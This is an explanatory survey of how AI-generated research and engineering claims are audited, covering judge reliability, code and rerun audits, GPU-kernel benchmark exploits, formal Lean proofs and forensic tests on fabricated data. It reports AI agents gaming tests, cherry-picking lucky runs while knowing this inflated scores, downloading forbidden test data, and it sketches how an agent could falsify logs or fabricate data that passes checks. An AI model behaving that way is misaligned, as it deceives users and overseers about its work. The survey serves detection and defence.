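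A submission had to satisfy every one of about 18 integrity criteria to pass, so small differences in a judge's strictness produce large differences in pass rates. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of criteria and its errors are independent, a flawless submission has a 70% chance of passing. At 5%, the chance drops to 40%. In the regrading, the share of criteria that Opus 5.5 failed per submission was only 5.4 percentage points lower on average, yet it passed twice as many papers.

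When a judge graded a submission more than once, its grades matched on at least 93% of criteria, but the two judges' grades matched each other on only 82%. Rerunning one judge would therefore not have revealed the disagreement. GPT-6 Astra was both the official judge and the most successful agent, so it may have favoured its own work. The second judge, Opus 5.5, also ranked OpenAI's agents first, ahead of Anthropic's and the open-weight models, so the ranking does not depend entirely on such a preference. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with 30 submissions this could be chance.

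A pass rate such as 21 out of 135 therefore depends on the judge as well as the agents. The faults the judge identified are safer to rely on, since anyone can check, for example, whether an agent ran nine seeds or ten.

### Reading the code and running it

ReAgent combines code reading with reruns, whereas Lee and colleagues' judge and the number-tracing program do not mainly test whether experiments work when repeated. It breaks a report into claims, finds the code for each, and notes any mismatch. It then runs the experiments, making only small repairs such as correcting a file path, and saves the commands and output as evidence.

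Shen and colleagues tested it on projects released by AutoSOTA, an automated research system. Of the 188 released projects, they excluded 92 because the report, the source code, the data or a trained model was missing. In 28 of the remaining 96, they found that the code did not match the report. The most common fault was a method that differed substantially from its description (ten projects), followed by test data or answers leaking into training or tuning (seven).

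The next table shows how three automated auditors, all using GPT-5.4, did at the code-reading stage. The counts follow from the accuracy and recall that Shen and colleagues report.

| Auditor | Mismatched projects flagged (of 28) | Consistent projects wrongly flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit, adapted from earlier work | 28 | 66 |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 19 | 47 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |

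Static-Audit had perfect recall because it flagged almost everything. ReAgent was much better, with 82% recall, but its false-positive rate was 24% and only 59% of its flags were correct, so a person would need to confirm each one. These figures also depend on a list of faults that Claude models proposed and three of the researchers checked. The researchers also inspected the projects without proposed faults, but any mismatch that both they and the models missed is counted as consistent.

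In the rerun stage, 33 projects reproduced their reported numbers, but in eight of them the code did not match the report. One report attributed a gain in accuracy to a particular way of adjusting for who receives a treatment, but the code used a different method. Reproducing the number in such a case can lend support to a false explanation of it. ReAgent caught seven of the eight mismatches by reading the code.

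ReAgent's rerun verdicts were right for 91% of projects, and both its verdicts were right for 71%. The 91% is less impressive given that about two-thirds of the projects failed to reproduce, so an auditor that always predicted failure would have been right for about two-thirds of them. The scoring also combined "blocked" with "mismatched", although Shen and colleagues separate the two in ReAgent's reports.

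### Auditors with a full history

An auditor can do more with well-organised records. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that saves every action and a copy of the code at each step. Audit agents that take no part in the research can search this history, repeat an analysis or restore an earlier state.

To test the audit agents, the researchers took 50 claims from a project on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor using GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965 with the project's full history. With only the report, it scored 0.268, below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims. Access to the files helped far more here than in Fei and colleagues' comparison, probably because a number can be inflated without contradicting anything else in the report.

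Auditors of two other systems did less well, partly because the evidence was harder to find. In one case, a report gave the share of stars with a certain kind of data as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The relevant summary omitted the true figure and only pointed to another file. In another case, the researchers had deleted a warning that the same data was used both to choose a model and to evaluate it, and all three auditors missed the deletion. As in Litvak's test of AI reviewers, a deletion was hard to detect, even though here the evidence for it was still in the files.

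Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. Four had the paper and code, and the other four also had the history and an audit agent. The second group found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the first. Of the 33 problems the second group reported, 14 matched a planted error, compared with one of 21 in the first. Some of the other reports may have identified real errors that were not planted. The difference between the groups is large, but each had only four people, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the history from that of the agent.

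The audit agents also found a fault that nobody had planted. In an early version of the protein project, the research agent had downloaded the test data despite being told not to. An audit agent traced some stored predictions to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The team restored the previous round, blocked the relevant web addresses, isolated the system files more strictly, and reran the research from there. A final report alone would probably not have revealed the download, and without the saved states the team would have had to discard the whole project.

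The main tests were easier in one respect because the researchers planted errors in the report after the research had finished, so the history still held the true values. An agent that wanted to deceive could have falsified the history as well.

### Accurate numbers in misleading papers

An audit that only traces numbers can miss selective reporting. In the InnovationEval case study in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a way of training language models, giving each 3,000 hours of computing. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after accounting for its extra training time.

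Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. The agents disclosed little or nothing about the near-identical training runs from which they had picked good results, though their transcripts show they knew that picking results this way would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Both agents also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on.

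Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". The number-tracing program could certify a score from the luckiest run, because that score is in the files under the right label. An auditor also has to ask how many other runs there were and why the agent chose this one. In this case the answers were in the transcripts. If the agents had handed in only the final code and its output, a rerun with new random seeds might have shown a lower score, but not that the agents had known a rerun would score lower.

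An agent can also accurately report a badly designed experiment. To catch this, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had people who had spent months on the same question review the agent's work. The researchers gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The people who wrote each paper then graded the results like conference submissions, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented the failures as findings even though the tests were too weak to support them.

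AI reviewers had already raised many of these problems when the agents sent them drafts during the work, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The auditors may have been somewhat biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had their own preferred approach. They also examined only two papers, although a repeat of one with a different model and software had similar faults. This kind of review is hard to scale, since each paper needs an expert who already knows the question and has days to spare.

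### Records the producer cannot alter

All these audits depend on the files and records the agent leaves, which are often insufficient. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of 135 submissions had inadequate files or records, and Shen and colleagues could not audit almost half of the AutoSOTA projects. If an undetermined verdict carries no penalty, a dishonest producer can avoid a contradiction by omitting a file, but counting it as a failure also fails honest authors whose data are private or too large to share. Lee and colleagues listed the required records in advance, including a plan written before the evaluation and a log for each seed, and treated a missing record as a fault in itself. This removes the advantage of omitting files, but only one submission passed the completeness gate.

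Even when records exist, they may be unreliable, because the agent usually wrote them. Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions in two settings, but its launch script included them in only one. It then wrote a program to check whether all the experiments were complete, using the list of experiments from the same script. The program reported "41/41" although four planned runs were missing, and the agent relied on that result in later reviews. Lee and colleagues found some kind of lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 agent histories they read.

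That was apparently an honest mistake. A dishonest agent could type 0.87487 into a result file under the right label without running anything, and the number-tracing program would accept it. The program doesn't rely on the agent's prose, notes or code, but it does rely on the result files. A rerun would expose the invented number unless the code just printed a stored value, which someone reading the code might notice. To avoid detection, the producer would have to make the paper, logs and code agree. None of these studies trained or instructed an agent to do so, and Shen and colleagues say they did not set out to model an adversary. The studies' detection rates therefore apply only to careless producers.

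Evidence is harder for an agent to fake if the software running it records each command and its output where the agent cannot write. Such a log would show that the battery agent ran 20 experiments and reported one. It would also show whether the agent wrote its plan before or after seeing the results, which a date in the agent's own file cannot establish. DiscoveryAgent's saved history is similar, but it protects the record only if the agent cannot access the storage. This is why the stricter isolation that the team added after the test-data download matters.

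Computing bills provide a cruder check. If a paper reports ten training runs of four hours each on one processor, the provider should have charged for at least 40 hours. A bill for 12 hours would contradict the paper regardless of what the agent's logs recorded, but a bill for 40 would be much weaker evidence in the paper's favor, because the agent could have used the time for something else.

A producer can also deposit a cryptographic hash of a file with an outside party. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and changing the file would almost certainly change the hash. This prevents the producer from rewriting a plan or dataset without detection after seeing the results. It does not show that the original contents were true, and a producer could deposit hashes of several plans and reveal only the convenient one, unless the outside party publishes how many it received.

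Reruns can use the same principle. If the auditor chooses the random seeds and runs the code on her own machine, the producer cannot select a lucky result in advance. She would need several runs, because scores vary between runs even when the producer is honest. If the standard deviation between runs is one percentage point, a single rerun one point below the paper's score would mean little. An average over 16 reruns that was one point below it would be four standard errors away, which would strongly suggest that the producer had picked a favourable run.

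A company can keep its agent from editing a log, but the company itself still controls the log, the software and often the computers. If the company wants the result to look good, a customer would need records from the cloud provider or another party with nothing to gain. For claims about physical objects, auditors also have to check where the data came from before it reached the computer. An auditor can trace the battery agent's 2.1% to a file of charging records, but to know whether the cells ever held that charge, she has to find out which instrument wrote the file and who could have edited it afterwards.

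## Engineering cases: performance claims, automatic tests and formal proofs

Claims about the speed of code should be among the easiest to check, because anyone who has the program and the right hardware can time it again. AI systems have still produced many false ones, often by exploiting a flaw in the automatic test that timed their code.

### A speedup that outsiders could rerun

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does thousands of calculations at once. AI models use kernels for operations such as multiplying matrices. Most researchers use the ready-made kernels in PyTorch, a programming library, but a specialist can sometimes write a faster one in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs.

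In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced that it had automated this work. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models translate PyTorch operations into CUDA and then propose faster versions. A test program timed each version and compared its output with PyTorch's, and the models built on the best versions so far. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). It also released more than 17,000 kernels that had passed its tests.

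People outside Sakana quickly tried the kernels, and one user found that a claimed speedup of about 150 times was actually a threefold slowdown. TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025) reports that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI blamed a subtle mistake in Sakana's code. He said the company had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, which should have made it "stop and think".

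Sakana published a postmortem the same week. Its system had found a memory exploit in the test program that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A kernel can run extremely fast if it doesn't have to produce the right answer. The company said the system could also exploit faults in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, tightened the test and promised revised results. In the amended report, the company credits a Twitter user, main_horse, with helping to identify the problem.

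The outsiders needed the published kernels and a GPU to show that the claim was false, and the test code to explain why. They did not need the AI system, its logs or the company's help. If Sakana had published only the paper, outsiders could have doubted the number but could not have rerun the kernels to check it. An auditor who traced the number to its source would probably have passed it, because it came from a real run and was correctly labelled.

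Sakana had all of this access and some warning before the announcement. Halfacree's original article says the company had already discarded some results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Lange, Prasad and colleagues say they checked their top kernels for accuracy and signs of cheating.

The largest speedups were the most likely to be false, because an exploit can produce a gain of any size. The amended report gives a median speedup of 1.52 times across the 186 tasks it counts as successes. A few false results barely change a median, however large they are, but a company that advertises its largest speedups is selecting the results most likely to contain errors.

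### A stricter benchmark

Sakana had used KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) reported that a new version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of them. Excluding the tasks with exploitable faults reduced the average to 1.49 times. Some of the cheating kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

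Their replacement, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several starting values and input sizes. KernelBench had used a single input size, so a kernel could pass without being useful for anything else. For two simple operations, the new system's kernels lost speed on sizes it had not tuned them for. For a more complex part of an image-recognition network, the gains carried over to such sizes. Sakana AI's announcement page now carries this paper's abstract.

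Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created KernelBench, has also revised its tests. *KernelBench v0.1* lists common exploits, such as kernels that do no work but pass because the test reads a correct answer left in memory, or kernels that do their work outside the timed period. After each repair, new exploits appeared that were often harder to detect. The lab recommends inspecting any high-scoring kernel by hand, even if it has passed every automatic check.

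Some of the tasks could be solved without doing the intended work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, removed 43 tasks for various faults, including tasks that asked for the mean of a softmax. A softmax turns *n* numbers into *n* positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/*n*. A program that returns 1/*n* without doing the calculation is right on every input, so testing it on new numbers cannot expose the shortcut.

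The lab also suggests comparing reported times with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. An Nvidia H100 GPU can do at most 990 trillion per second at the precision in the lab's example, so the job takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Any shorter reported time is false, however it was produced. Like the GRIM test for survey averages, this check needs only the reported number and can't catch a plausible falsehood. If PyTorch took 0.5 milliseconds, a fake threefold speedup would give 0.167 milliseconds and pass.

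### Held-out tests of AI-written kernels

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured how often AI-written kernels keep their speed under new conditions. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) worked on 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model rewrote a kernel, and the search program kept the new version if it scored better in a few test settings, such as particular grid sizes. The model saw the kernel's speed in each setting. After the last round, Gallego tested the final kernel in one setting not used in the search.

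The models improved the starting kernel by at least 5% in 53 searches. In 16 of these (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out setting.

| Reason the gain did not carry over | Kernels |
|---|---|
| The model had tuned the kernel only for the tested settings | 9 |
| The kernel gave wrong answers in the new setting | 2 |
| The method suited only the tested data or sizes | 3 |
| The improvement was genuine, but the hardware left no room for a gain | 2 |

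Many kernels in the first group checked which setting they were running in. For one cryptographic task, every test setting used the value 2, and Opus 4.7 wrote a fast method for 2 and a slow one for other values. The kernel was 8.1 times faster than the original in the tests but 10% slower when the value was 3. Nobody had asked the model to game the test, and it openly described 2 as "the benchmark case".

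In 12 of the 16 failures, the kernel ran within 12% of its original speed in the new setting, so the user would mainly lose the promised gain. Of the other four, two gave wrong answers and two ran at about a third or a quarter of the original speed. A held-out test that checked only for right answers would have caught just two of the 16.

The 30% figure includes two genuine improvements but leaves out some gaming. The instructions for three tasks accidentally revealed the held-out setting, and four kernels passed with code written specially for it. When Gallego hid that information and repeated the searches, the special code disappeared, and one kernel's held-out speed fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times. Hiding a setting protects a test only if a model can't guess it. One model wrote code for a standard cryptographic size that it had probably learned in training, but two of the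 grid-size tests worked because the held-out sizes were not powers of two.

Running the kernel caught more than rules and code inspection did. One task forbade writing test values into the program as constants, so the model had the kernel read the value at run time and choose a method based on it. A simple search of the code would find such choices, but one of the worst failures contained none. Opus had rewritten a shared routine, which doubled the kernel's speed in the tested mode but cut it to 0.34 times the original in a mode Opus never mentioned.

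The study used one type of chip and ran each search once. Gallego later repeated three of the Opus searches. One produced a kernel that exploited the test in a different way and lost almost exactly as much speed as before, and another no longer produced a gain. The 30% rate is therefore less certain than the finding that ordinary selection can lead to gaming without instructions to cheat.

### How feedback uses up a test

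Each round of feedback gives a model some information about the test settings. Gallego puts a limit on how misleading the final score can become. Suppose a tester draws *N* settings at random and the model receives *k* bits of feedback. Except with probability *β*, the measured score exceeds the true average by at most

*r* = *B*√(((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/*β*)) / 2*N*)

*B* is the width of the range of possible scores. Ten rounds that each report only "better" or "not better" give ten bits. With three settings and *β* = 5%, *r* is 1.33*B*, which is more than the whole range, so the formula guarantees nothing. Reducing *r* to a tenth of the range takes about 530 settings, compared with about 150 for a program fixed in advance. If the model receives exact timings instead of one bit per round, the formula requires about 67,000 settings. These are worst-case figures, but Gallego also proves that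 a program that can recognise individual settings can inflate its score at the same rate, up to a constant factor.

A workshop study at ICLR 2026, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, found that agents gamed tests more often the longer they searched. The agents could see one set of tests, while the researchers kept a second set hidden. On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimisations improved the visible score without improving the hidden one, compared with 46.8% on a set of algorithm problems. The share rose from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking agents to criticise their own work cut the KernelBench figure by 17 to 19 points in some cases, but it had no consistent effect on the algorithm problems and sometimes made gaming more common. The researchers later developed this work into *SpecBench* (2026), which measures gaming in longer programming projects.

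Longer optimisation doesn't always have this effect. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a procedure repeatedly rewrote the software that guides an agent and kept the versions with better grades. Later versions gamed kernel tests less often than earlier ones across 38 held-out combinations of task and context. The grades came from other kinds of task, so the procedure did not reward tricks that worked on kernel tests. That may explain the difference, although the researchers could not identify which rewrites reduced the gaming.

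### Finding and repairing exploits automatically

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first told three leading AI models to pass the tests for 1,968 command-line tasks without solving the tasks. The models succeeded on 323 (16%). Many of these tests had several independent weaknesses, so repairing one would have left the others exploitable.

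Their method assigns three roles to language models. A hacker tries to pass the test without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the test to block that exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the program keeps the change only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the program reaches its round limit. Fixers working on different tasks share their repairs.

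The hacker can also read the test's code, which an agent taking the test normally cannot. Speedup is the reference program's time divided by the new program's time, so a cheat can inflate it by slowing the reference program. Hackers that could read the code found a way to do this twice on one task and reported a speedup of 93,862 times. A model without the code did not find it in 49 attempts.

The researchers ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and evaluated the repaired tests with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's submissions that passed.

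| Benchmark | Submission | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Exploit from a published report | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Attacker's own exploit | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Honest solution | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench | Exploit from a published report | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Attacker's own exploit | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench | Honest solution | 76% | 65% |

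Claude Opus 4.7's own exploits on KernelBench also fell from 61% to 0%. The loop had no list of the published exploits, so its repairs stop some attacks it was not given.

The zeros on KernelBench are weaker evidence than they look. Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the test, so the attackers could not adapt to the repairs. The loop's own hacker could adapt, and it was still finding new exploits when the researchers stopped after about 24 hours. An attack also counted as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12 times. This excludes cheats that report a twofold speedup, which is much closer to what real optimisation achieves.

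When all 49 attacks fail, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the success rate. The 133 attacks based on published exploits used only 15 strategies, so they count as fewer than 133 independent trials. Protection also didn't improve steadily. Gemini's own exploits passed 2% of the time after the second round, 61% after the fifth and 0% by the eighth.

Repairs can also make a test reject honest work. For KernelBench, the researchers saved money by replacing the solver with a fixed reference solution. That solution did not use a standard PyTorch function that many honest kernels need, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking it. The final test rejected every honest submission until the researchers had a model relax the repairs. The 98% in the table comes from the relaxed version.

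A pass on the repaired tests was still more informative on Terminal Bench, whose tasks are more varied. If a fifth of submissions were attackers' own exploits, the exploits' share of passing submissions would fall from 11% to 6%. But the repaired tests accept only 65% of honest solutions, down from 76%. One repaired test compared a statistical program with a reference and rejected legitimate variations.

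Repairing a test cannot help if the test has no way to check the required behaviour. In one task, an agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the test can check only that the file is gone. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different testing environment.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A speed test covers the settings someone chose, while a proof can cover every case at once. A formal proof spells out each step in enough detail for a computer to check it against the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean, the program mathematicians most often use to check such proofs.

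Lean's core, called the kernel (unrelated to GPU kernels), accepts a proof step only if a fixed rule allows it. For example, a proof that has established *A* and "if *A* then *B*" may conclude *B*. The kernel checks that both occurrences of *A* mean the same thing under its rules, and rejects the step if they don't. It checks each step against its rules until it reaches the theorem.

The kernel checks every step, so a longer proof takes more computing time but cannot hide a flaw the way a long natural-language argument can. Confident wording and a famous author also have no effect on the result.

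In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI had written in 11 days. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had completed a proof that a computer could check. Anthropic's version has 13 million lines, but a reader can trust the result without following them if the formal statement is right and the kernel works.

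Running the check can still require unusually powerful hardware. In the blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a mathematician describes examining the proof at Anthropic's request. His own computer ran out of memory, so he declined to vouch for the work until Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The check then succeeded, but on a machine supplied by the company that had produced the proof.

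### Whether the statement says what its author meant

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because it allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed without anyone noticing the error.

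Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built such a case in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The natural way to write this for an even number *n* is *p* + *q* = *n*, where *p* and *q* are prime, but Karazoupis in effect required *p* + *q* − *n* = 0.

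In ordinary arithmetic the two are equivalent. But in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the formula for every even number from 6 upwards, even though 3 + 3 is not 20. The proof passed all six kernel checks run by a service that checks Lean proofs. This result was correct, because the formal statement is true. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, and the pair added up to the target only for 6.

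Mismatches also occur without intent to mislead. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counts about 38 papers, out of 290 with code, in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary in the paper. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the check covers the conjecture.

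Somebody who knows Lean can compare a short statement with the original in minutes, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Xena's author has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

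He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. Most accidental errors in the definitions would presumably make the classification false, and so impossible to prove. This argument offers little protection against a producer who, like Karazoupis, chooses an error to make the proof easy.

A correct formal theorem also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. An AI that translates a paper into Lean succeeds when the code passes, so it can replace a faulty argument with a sound one. The theorem would then be true even though the paper's reasoning was wrong. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose,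 but this worst-case result does not show how often translations go wrong.

### Errors in the proof checker

The kernel is itself a program, and developers fixed two serious bugs in it in July 2026. Lean files can contain programs that help build proofs, and both bugs let a malicious program of this kind make the kernel accept any statement, even a contradiction. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from people one does not trust.

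The second bug did affect Comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It passed only because it exploited the bug. The developers received a reduced example on 28 July and issued a fix one hour later, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

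A second, independently written checker helps against accidental errors, and one called nanoda did not have this bug. But a single proof can exploit different bugs in two checkers at once (Lean's notes for version 4.32.2, 2026). Kumar demonstrated this with a separate flaw in nanoda, which has since been fixed. A producer who can run both checkers in private can search for such a combination, just as an author can revise a paper until it satisfies several reviewers. Unlike a reviewer's verdict, however, a formal check can be rerun in full once the checker is repaired.

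A formal proof shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they hold in a particular experiment. Gallego used Lean to check the mathematics of the feedback formula, taking two standard inequalities as given. The check confirms that the limit follows if a tester draws the settings at random, but it cannot confirm that any real benchmark's settings were drawn that way, or that a GPU ran as fast as its timer reported.

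## Observations from the published record: data, images and references

Most scientific papers include neither code a reader can rerun nor a proof a computer can check. An outsider has only the article, with its averages, test statistics, images and reference list. Investigators have developed tests that use only this material, and they now run some of them on millions of papers.

### Numbers that cannot occur

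The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. For example, whole-number answers from 20 people cannot have a mean of 3.48, because a total of 69 gives 3.45 and the next possible total, 70, gives 3.50.

The GRIM test works best on small groups. If 20 people give whole-number scores, their mean can have only 20 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99, so a random mean has an 80% chance of failing. With 75 people the chance is 25%, and with 100 or more every mean reported to two decimal places passes. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, searched 260 psychology articles and found 71 with suitable data. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 articles but received only nine datasets, so 12 articles could not be checked this way. All nine datasets confirmed a reporting error.

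A result can also fail the test because the investigator misunderstood how the data were collected. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) recounts a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic assumed that each participant had given one whole-number rating, which made several means look impossible. The experimenters replied that each score was an average of two or three ratings, which made some of the means possible. Similarly, if the 20 people above had each answered three questions, there would be 60 answers, and a total of 209 would give a mean of 3.48.

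Whether a reported mean is judged impossible can depend on the rounding rule. The same commentary calls means of 5.67 and 5.77 impossible in a trial with 40 patients per group. A total of 227 gives exactly 5.675, which becomes 5.68 if halves are rounded up and 5.67 if they are rounded down. Brown and Heathers accepted either, so both means would pass under their rule. The journal later retracted the trial article after wider concerns about its data and p-values.

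Statcheck applies similar logic to p-values. If a paper reports *t* = 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom and *p* = 0.04, the numbers conflict, because a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The error moves the result below the usual 0.05 threshold. Perfect agreement can be suspicious too. Statistical software works from unrounded data, so recalculating a test from the printed averages usually gives a slightly different answer. If one of those averages is impossible and the recalculation still matches exactly, Brown and Heathers suspect that someone typed invented averages into an online calculator.

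An AI model that can run code passes both tests if it first invents individual records and then computes the statistics from them. For example, it can generate 20 answers, ten 3s and ten 4s, and have a program average them. The mean, 3.50, is a whole number divided by 20, and the program computes the p-value from the same records. An investigator needs the individual records to detect this kind of fabrication.

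### Invented patients

In November 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare used GPT-4 and its data-analysis tool to fabricate a clinical trial of two corneal transplant methods. They published the result in *JAMA Ophthalmology* to demonstrate the danger. *Nature* then asked two outside researchers, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to examine the data. According to the Brazilian magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*, Wilkinson and Lu found many patients whose names did not match their recorded sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no relationship between eye measurements before and after surgery.

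The test on ages assumes that among 300 adults, about 30 should have an age ending in each digit, so a large excess of 7s and 8s needs an explanation. A better-known test, Benford's law, predicts that about 30% of numbers start with 1. It suits data that range from tens to millions, such as town populations, and doesn't apply to ages or eye measurements.

A blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, reported more signs of fabrication in the same dataset. The dataset had no missing values, unusually many patients aged exactly 17, and planned operations at weekends. But the blogger did not expect eyesight before and after surgery to be strongly related, which casts doubt on one of Wilkinson and Lu's signs. Experts can disagree about what real patients' data look like, and therefore about which patterns are suspicious.

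The original team then tested whether a forger could use such criticism to make fake data harder to detect. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets and ran 304 statistical tests on them, of which 103 (34%) found signs of fabrication. They used the results to write detailed instructions for a customised version of the model, which then produced 12 more datasets. Only 14 tests (5%) found signs of fabrication in the new datasets, and four of the 12 passed as authentic.

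With so few datasets, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about a tenth to two-thirds. But the datasets were revised only once, and someone interviewed by Medical Technology in 2023 had predicted that forgers would fix flaws this way. GPT-4o is also old by the standards of late 2026, so a forger with a current model and several rounds of testing would probably do better.

Invented data can also mislead honest researchers. Adrian Barnett, who studies research integrity, found that 135 published papers had used three dubious datasets from Kaggle, a public data-sharing site (reported in Kovac, *Fake papers, flawed research and AI*, 2026). Gibson and colleagues examined two large Kaggle datasets, on stroke and diabetes, that researchers had used to build models for predicting patients' risk. They concluded that the data were probably simulated or fabricated (quoted in Duke AI Health, *AI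 Health Roundup*, 2026). An auditor could trace every number in such a paper to its data file and rerun the analysis without finding the problem.

### Generated images

Biologists use a western blot to see whether a sample contains a particular protein. They separate the sample's proteins by size, transfer them to a membrane and add an antibody that sticks to the protein of interest. Each sample occupies its own strip, called a lane, where a dark band marks the protein. Blots often appear in fraudulent papers, and their few dark bands on a pale background give a detector little to examine.

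For *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, Gosselin (2025) made 48 fake blots with ChatGPT and took 48 real ones from articles published in 2015. Three free websites rated how likely each image was to be AI-generated, and Gosselin counted any rating above 50% as a flag. He repeated the test after cropping each image from four lanes to two. Each count below is out of 48.

| Detector | Fakes flagged, four lanes | Real blots flagged, four lanes | Fakes flagged, two lanes | Real blots flagged, two lanes |
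|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 46 | 22 | 28 | 4 |
| Illuminarty | 34 | 28 | 10 | 8 |
| Hive Moderation | 9 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The detector Is It AI? caught nearly all the full-size fake blots but also flagged almost half of the real ones. If one blot in ten were AI-made, only 19% of its flags would be correct, and if one in 200 were, only about 1% would be. Cropping the images reduced the false alarms but increased the number of missed fakes from two to 20, so a forger could improve the odds of escaping detection just by showing fewer lanes.

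Specialised detectors look more promising. *Forensic analysis of synthetically generated western blot images* tested some on more than 14,000 real and 24,000 synthetic blots, and found good accuracy even though the detectors had never trained on fake blots. Those fakes came from older image generators, and Gosselin's fakes date from May 2024, so neither result shows how well detectors would do on the output of a 2026 model. Gosselin also tested only PNG screenshots and warned that other formats might change the results. JPEG compression, which is common in published figures, discards fine detail that a detector may need.

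### Fabricated references

References are much easier to check than data or images because public databases list most of the scientific literature. A checker can look up whether a cited paper exists without expertise in the subject or access to the author's files.

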